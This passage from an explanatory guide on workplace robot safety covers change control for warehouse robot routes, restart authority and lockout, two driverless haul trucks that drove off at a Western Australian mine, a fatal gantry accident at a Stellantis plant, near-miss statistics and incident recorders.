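| New floor coating or cleaning hours | The floor has enough grip | Measure the stopping distance, wet and dry |
| New contractor, shift or agency staff | People near the robots know the rules | Score exposure again and brief the newcomers |
| Higher throughput target | Staff have time to follow procedures | Compare logged stoppages with emergency stops and gate openings |

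Fitting a wheel with a harder tyre reopens the assessment, because the wheel may grip less. If the new wheel is identical to the old one, the technician should still test the brakes, but the assessment does not need to be reopened. A temporary detour needs the same check as a permanent route, and an end date so that it does not become permanent without approval.

Such a broad procedure could slow the site down so much that people stop declaring changes. The firm can reduce this risk by approving common changes in advance, for example three tested detours for a blocked aisle. It can also let any employee take a robot out of service immediately and do the paperwork later. Closing an aisle is more complicated, because the fleet planner may send the same traffic down another one.

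### Releasing a new route

The person who benefits from a change should not be the only one to approve it. In the warehouse, a fleet engineer can prepare a route or an update, but the control system should accept it only after the safety officer has approved it. The purchase contract should forbid the manufacturer from installing updates remotely without that approval. If the officer is on holiday, her deputy decides, and if there is no deputy, the old version stays in use.

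Suppose the engineer wants to send robots past the second canteen door.

1. The engineer draws the route on a copy of the map and writes down why the site needs it.
2. The safety officer walks it at lunchtime and again at night with people who work there, then scores the hazards again.
3. Maintenance staff paint the crossing and put up signs while the route is still switched off.
4. Shift managers tell each shift in person, and reception tells contractors and visitors as they arrive.
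5. One robot drives the route slowly with an observer beside it.
6. The officer releases the route to the fleet and sets a date to count the people again.

Signs have to go up before the robots arrive, which did not happen before the water cart collision. When the warehouse closes a route, the robots should leave it before anyone removes the signs.

A notice on a board reaches only the people who read it, so the shift manager can check by asking a picker, a cleaner and a forklift driver where the robots now turn. If any of them doesn't know, the new route stays off for that shift. A contractor who comes once a year is unlikely to remember an email from March, so the briefing has to be part of the permit that lets him start work.

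Going back to an earlier software version also needs a check. The old version may contain a map without the new crossing.

### American standards for employers

International robot standards do not address employers, but two recent American ones do. The robotics trade association A3 (2026) published one of them, *R15.08-3*, for users of industrial mobile robots. A3 describes it as guidance on keeping risk acceptable over the whole life of the machinery, with an emphasis on safe use, risk assessment and managing changes to both the robots' application and the "current operating environment".

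An employer can compare the site's current conditions with the "specified operating environment" that, according to ANSI, the manufacturer documents under Part 1. If the manufacturer specified a dry floor and trained staff, but the site now has nightly scrubbing and school visits, the employer needs to resolve both differences before the robots run in those conditions.

Part 3 of R15.06-2025 is the equivalent for fixed robots. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* reports that American and Canadian experts developed it together. A factory with welding arms and delivery robots needs both documents. They are voluntary, but an employer that ignores them may find it harder to argue that nobody recognised the dangers of an unmanaged change.

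### Two haul trucks that drove off

Sometimes the site changes within seconds. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes an incident at a mine after part of its wireless network failed.

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage for the autonomous trucks broke down.
2. Two driverless haul trucks stopped, and staff believed that both had lost communications. In fact both were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and a "safety bubble" around those vehicles was holding the trucks in place.
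3. The mine sent two operators to board the trucks and recover them manually.
4. Staff believed that no autonomous truck there could start again by itself, and gave instructions to deactivate the other vehicles in the area.
5. As the operators moved to board, someone deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles. Its bubble disappeared, and with it the only thing holding the trucks.
6. The trucks returned to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward.
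7. One operator climbed into the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks were in "exception mode", in which they wait for a problem to clear and then carry on. They were not suspended, and WorkSafe WA says trucks in exception mode are unsafe to approach. A light on each truck showed its mode, but the operators did not look at it. WorkSafe WA suggests that earlier network trouble may have made them less alert to the danger.

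Whoever deactivated the last vehicle had no reason to think that doing so would start a truck. An STPA control diagram could have revealed the connection if the analysts had drawn the bubble as a command to the trucks and "deactivate" as the action that ends that command. They would then have had to ask when ending it is unsafe, and one answer is when someone is climbing a ladder on the truck.

WorkSafe WA also lists a lack of clarity about the modes, limited redundancy in the network, and the ability of staff to override critical safety functions. It required the industry to review its boarding procedures. Mines should base these procedures on the manufacturer's recommendations, train and assess their staff, and observe them carrying out the task. They should assess the risk of any manual override, keep the network robust, and define safe states, recognisable in the field, for approaching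 a truck. They should also consider moving stranded trucks by remote control or in a "follow me" mode.

Remote recovery is probably the best of these measures because nobody has to walk up to the truck. WorkSafe WA lists the trucks' failure to detect a person about to board as a contributory cause, but it doesn't require such detection in its actions. It also doesn't explicitly require a truck to stay still until the person boarding releases it, though a well-defined safe state could include that.

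### Who may stop the robots, and who may restart them

Anyone on the site, including a visitor, should be able to stop a robot without asking permission. If someone stops all twelve robots for ten minutes over a false alarm, the warehouse loses two hours of robot time, or $40 at the invented rate of $20 an hour. A manager who demands an explanation for each stop saves very little and teaches people to hesitate. But staff need to know which machines are dangerous when they stop, such as a haul truck just beyond a crest.

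Restarting needs stricter control because people tend to approach a stopped machine. Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots or similar machines, only about 20% of which happened while the machine was running automatically without a disturbance. Each shift should have one named person who may restart the robots, and a deputy. If the only authorised person works days, the night crew will restart the robots without authorisation.

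Whoever restarts the robot should first find out why it stopped, even if it works again, because the fault may return while somebody is underneath. They should then account for everyone who went in. This is usually done by lockout, where each worker puts a personal padlock on the switch that cuts the machine's power and only that worker removes it. The machine can't start until every padlock is off.

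The person restarting the robots has to look at the area itself, not just at a map in the control room. Robots should start slowly and one at a time, because if the whole fleet restarts together, people have to avoid several machines at once.

Operators at the mine had to approach the trucks before they could attach a lock, so lockout alone would not have been enough. The control room should first suspend the truck in a way that no other event can undo. The operators should then confirm from a safe distance that the truck's light shows the suspended mode before they approach it and apply their own lock.

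### The death of Ronald Adams

Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old tradesman, died on 7 April 2025 at Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. The Blade's *Employee killed in workplace accident at Dundee Engine Plant* (2025) reported that day that the sheriff's office received the call at about 1:25 a.m. and found a man seriously injured by a machine. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2025), a political publication that has campaigned over the case and cites public records and the autopsy report, Adams was repairing an industrial washer when an overhead gantry that moves engine parts into it started up. A colleague found him pinned to a conveyor beneath the gantry.

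There is still no official explanation for why the gantry moved. The state's safety regulator, MIOSHA, had published no findings by late July 2026 and said only that the "case remains open", according to the World Socialist Web Site's *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026).

Adams's widow is suing. The Detroit News obtained the court papers. *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, an article in the Serbian newspaper Novosti, relays The Detroit News's account and calls the gantry a robot arm. None of the following claims is an official finding.

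| Claim | Who makes it | Reply or status |
|---|---|---|
| A special key had electronically bypassed a safeguard, so a person could work on the washer while the machinery around it was not in a safe mode | Adams's widow | The family's lawyer says there is no evidence that Adams himself used the key |
| The plant lacked adequate guards and safe working procedures | Adams's widow | Stellantis asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit, and the judge refused |
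| The robot system had moved while in a test mode two days earlier | A worker who reported the problem | Nobody has publicly established that the two movements had the same cause |
| The accident would not have happened if Stellantis had used safe working procedures | Fives Cinetic, named in the lawsuit as the washer's supplier | This is a company's defence to the lawsuit |

The judge's refusal lets the case continue but does not decide whether the widow is right. ClubAlfa's *Corporate safety mantras fail* quotes a Stellantis spokesperson as saying that employee safety is "at the forefront of every decision we make". It also attributes to "plant attorneys" the argument that the accident would not have happened if nobody had purposely defeated the safety protocols. This resembles Fives Cinetic's reply, so it is unclear whether Stellantis itself has argued it.

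A worker at the plant, identified only as Nick, told the World Socialist Web Site (2025) that managers commonly handed out "cheater keys" so that people could work on machines that were still active. He also said he had seen text messages in which unit leaders told staff to start machines before signing off that the lockout had been properly removed. No regulator has confirmed his claims.

The case matters for change control because the plant was being converted to build a new four-cylinder engine. During a conversion, machines run in test modes, outside firms come and go, and people may have good reasons to override a safeguard briefly. The danger is that they leave the override in place after the job is done. Novosti's account also does not rule out that one person used the key and another was hurt.

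A site can treat every bypass as a change that needs a release. The safety officer issues the bypass key to one named person for one job, a sign at the machine shows that the safeguard is off, and the machine cannot return to automatic running until the key is back. Some jobs, such as teaching an arm a new position, require the machine to move with a gate open, so banning keys would probably lead workers to use them in secret. For those jobs, a safety function should hold the machine to a slow speed.

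If a machine moves unexpectedly, it should stay locked out until an engineer has explained the movement, even if nobody was hurt. If the engineer can't reproduce the movement, the site should keep people away from the machine and leave the report open. It is not publicly known what the Dundee plant did with the report made two days before Adams died.

Adams was arguably a bystander as well as a maintenance worker, because he was working on the washer when the machine that loaded it killed him. A lockout procedure written for one machine at a time would not protect someone in his position.

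### Temporary and contract workers

Contractors' employees are often the last to hear about a change. *Worker sues after losing arm in machinery incident at Tenn. tire plant* (NewsChannel 5) reports that a contractor's employee had been at the plant for about five months when she was assigned to clean a tyre-making machine in December 2025. She alleges that others switched it on without her knowledge while she was still nearby, and that it had no guard, lock or warning tag. A belt trapped her hand, and she lost her arm. Her allegations have not been proved in court. The machine was not a robot, but a cleaner beside a robot arm faces the same danger.

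When several firms are involved, each may assume that another has briefed a worker, so the contract between them should name the person who does it. The briefing on robots should take place on the floor and cover where they drive, how to stop one, what a stopped robot may do next, and whom to call. The worker should then show that she can stop a robot, because her signature on a form is little evidence that she understood the briefing if she reads the form's language poorly.

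Temporary workers who clean or clear machines also need their own padlocks. Without one, a cleaner depends on a stranger remembering that she is there. The person who restarts the machine should have a list of everyone assigned to the area, including people the site does not employ. Agency staff may fear losing their next shift if they stop the line, so the firm should tell the agency in writing that stopping the line will never count against anyone.

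### What near misses can predict

A near miss is an event that could have injured someone but did not. Near misses are far more common than injuries, so they reveal problems sooner. For example, Winfield and colleagues report that England's National Health Service receives over 2 million safety reports a year, of which about 50,000, or one in forty, involve moderate or severe harm or death.

A warehouse can collect reports on paper, by text message or in a short conversation at the end of a shift. Contractors and visitors will rarely look for a form, so the receptionist can ask them as they leave whether a robot surprised them. The safety officer should tell each person what she did about their report, since people soon stop reporting if nothing happens. A fall in the number of reports may therefore mean that people have given up on reporting.

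The reports can also help to estimate how much the site has yet to discover. Suppose the warehouse has 200 reports and sorts them into kinds, such as "load snagged a cart" or "robot reversed towards a person". Fourteen kinds appear only once. Then

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all events = 14 ÷ 200 = 7%

This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If we set aside one of the 200 reports at random, its kind is missing from the other 199 only if it was one of the fourteen reports whose kind appeared once. The chance of that is 14 in 200. The next event is in almost the same position as the report set aside, so its chance of being a new kind is about the same.

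If the true chance is 7%, the chance that at least one of the next twenty events is of a new kind is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. The officer should expect surprises and keep some time free to deal with them.

If ten kinds appear exactly twice, the estimate's approximate 95% margin of error is 2 × √(14 + 2 × 10) ÷ 200, or about 6 percentage points either way. The true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%.

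It also depends on several assumptions.

- *The site stays the same.* Events have to come from the same mix of causes before and after. If the warehouse adds a new product line, the officer should start a separate count.
- *Events are independent.* If one torn roll of film causes ten snags in a night, they count as one event, not ten.
- *The categories are fixed in advance.* If every report is its own kind, the answer is always 100%. If everything goes under "robot incident", it is 0%.
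- *People report every kind equally readily.* Pickers may report blocked aisles while nobody reports close calls at night, and the formula cannot correct for kinds that never reach the officer.

The 7% is a share of events, so it doesn't give the number of new events per year or how badly they might hurt someone. The 3/T bound from clean hours puts an upper limit on the rate of dangerous events, but gives no information about what kind they are.

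Comparing periods is more useful than relying on a single figure. If the first 60 reports after a new product line arrives include nine kinds seen only once, the estimate for that period is 15%. With so few reports, the increase could be chance, and a smaller collection usually contains a larger share of one-off reports. The officer should therefore compare this estimate with one based on the first 60 reports from before the change. If the earlier estimate was much lower, she has a reason to keep observers on the floor for longer.

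### What a recorder should save

Investigators often have to rely on people who saw only the last second of an event. Winfield and colleagues propose fitting all robots with a recorder like an aircraft's, which they call an ethical black box. It would store sensor data, the control system's commands to the motors, the positions of the robot and its joints, the battery level, the state of the wireless connection and the software's main decisions. They designed it for robots in homes and public places, but the same data would be useful in a warehouse.

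For an industrial fleet, the log should also contain the software and map versions, the load, the robot's mode, the reason for each stop, and who overrode or restarted what. At the mine, an entry such as "held by a nearby vehicle, will resume when it clears" would have been more useful than "stopped", especially if it had appeared on a screen in front of the person sending the operators out.

Storage is limited, so recorders overwrite old data. Winfield and colleagues report that aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. If a cleaner mentions on Monday that a robot brushed past her on Friday, a 25-hour recorder will have overwritten the evidence. The firm should keep a longer summary log, and after any near miss someone should copy the detailed data before the robot goes back to work.

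A recorder also misses whatever the robot's sensors miss. In the accident with the trailing film, it would show a clear protective field and perhaps a slight rise in motor force when the cart caught. Investigators would still need photographs of the aisle, the piece of film, and the cleaner's account. Cameras would help, but staff may object to constant filming, particularly if managers can use it to measure their pace. A firm can limit use of the footage to safety investigations and delete recordings that nobody needs.

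### Investigating without waiting for an injury

Winfield and colleagues describe four stages of an investigation: gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions and carrying out remedies. For the second stage, they recommend why-because analysis, which maps how events led to one another. An investigator tests each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The map also includes things that should have happened but did not.

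Applying the test to the haul trucks separates two problems. The trucks would not have driven off if they had been suspended, so exception mode was a cause of the movement. If the operators had looked at the mode lights, the trucks would still have moved, but the operators would probably have stood further back. Better lights could therefore reduce the danger, but trucks would still start when somebody deactivated another vehicle.

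In a fictional example by Winfield and colleagues, a home robot fails to call for help after an elderly woman falls. Repeated cleaning with disinfectant, which the building's managers required, has damaged its sensors. Its connection to the home's central hub has also failed, and the woman's alarm bracelet would have needed the same hub. The investigators first recommend a backup connection. Advice to the cleaner comes last, much as warnings do in a risk assessment.

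Airlines usually keep such inquiries separate from discipline and legal liability so that people can admit mistakes. Winfield and colleagues cite the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure they did not fully control. WorkSafe WA's list of direct causes correctly begins with the operators trying to board trucks that were not under their control, but an investigator who stopped there would have missed the bubble.

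Keeping blame out of an investigation is harder after a death. Regulators may prosecute, families may sue, and a company's lawyers may advise staff to write down as little as possible. The Adams case had produced no official findings after more than 15 months, and a site cannot wait that long to learn whether its own machines have the same weakness. Winfield and colleagues note that investigations within a single organisation often take days or weeks. There is little reason for a near-miss investigation to take longer, since nobody was hurt and there is no lawsuit.

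Mines can also compare their incident files with the experiences of people who work beside the trucks. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), a doctoral thesis, did this for one site in Western Australia. If drivers describe a frightening kind of event that never appears in the files, the reporting system is missing it.

Official statistics will not fill such gaps soon. Winfield and colleagues searched OSHA's online records for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. They also quote an earlier NIOSH figure of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, although Layne later identified only 41 over a slightly longer period. Without an official code for robots, such totals will probably continue to differ.

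A firm can add the missing codes to its own reports at almost no cost. Each report should give the type of robot, its mode, whether the person had any part in its task, who employed them, and what had changed on the site in the previous month. After a year, the safety officer can count how many events followed a change and how many of those changes had gone through the release procedure.
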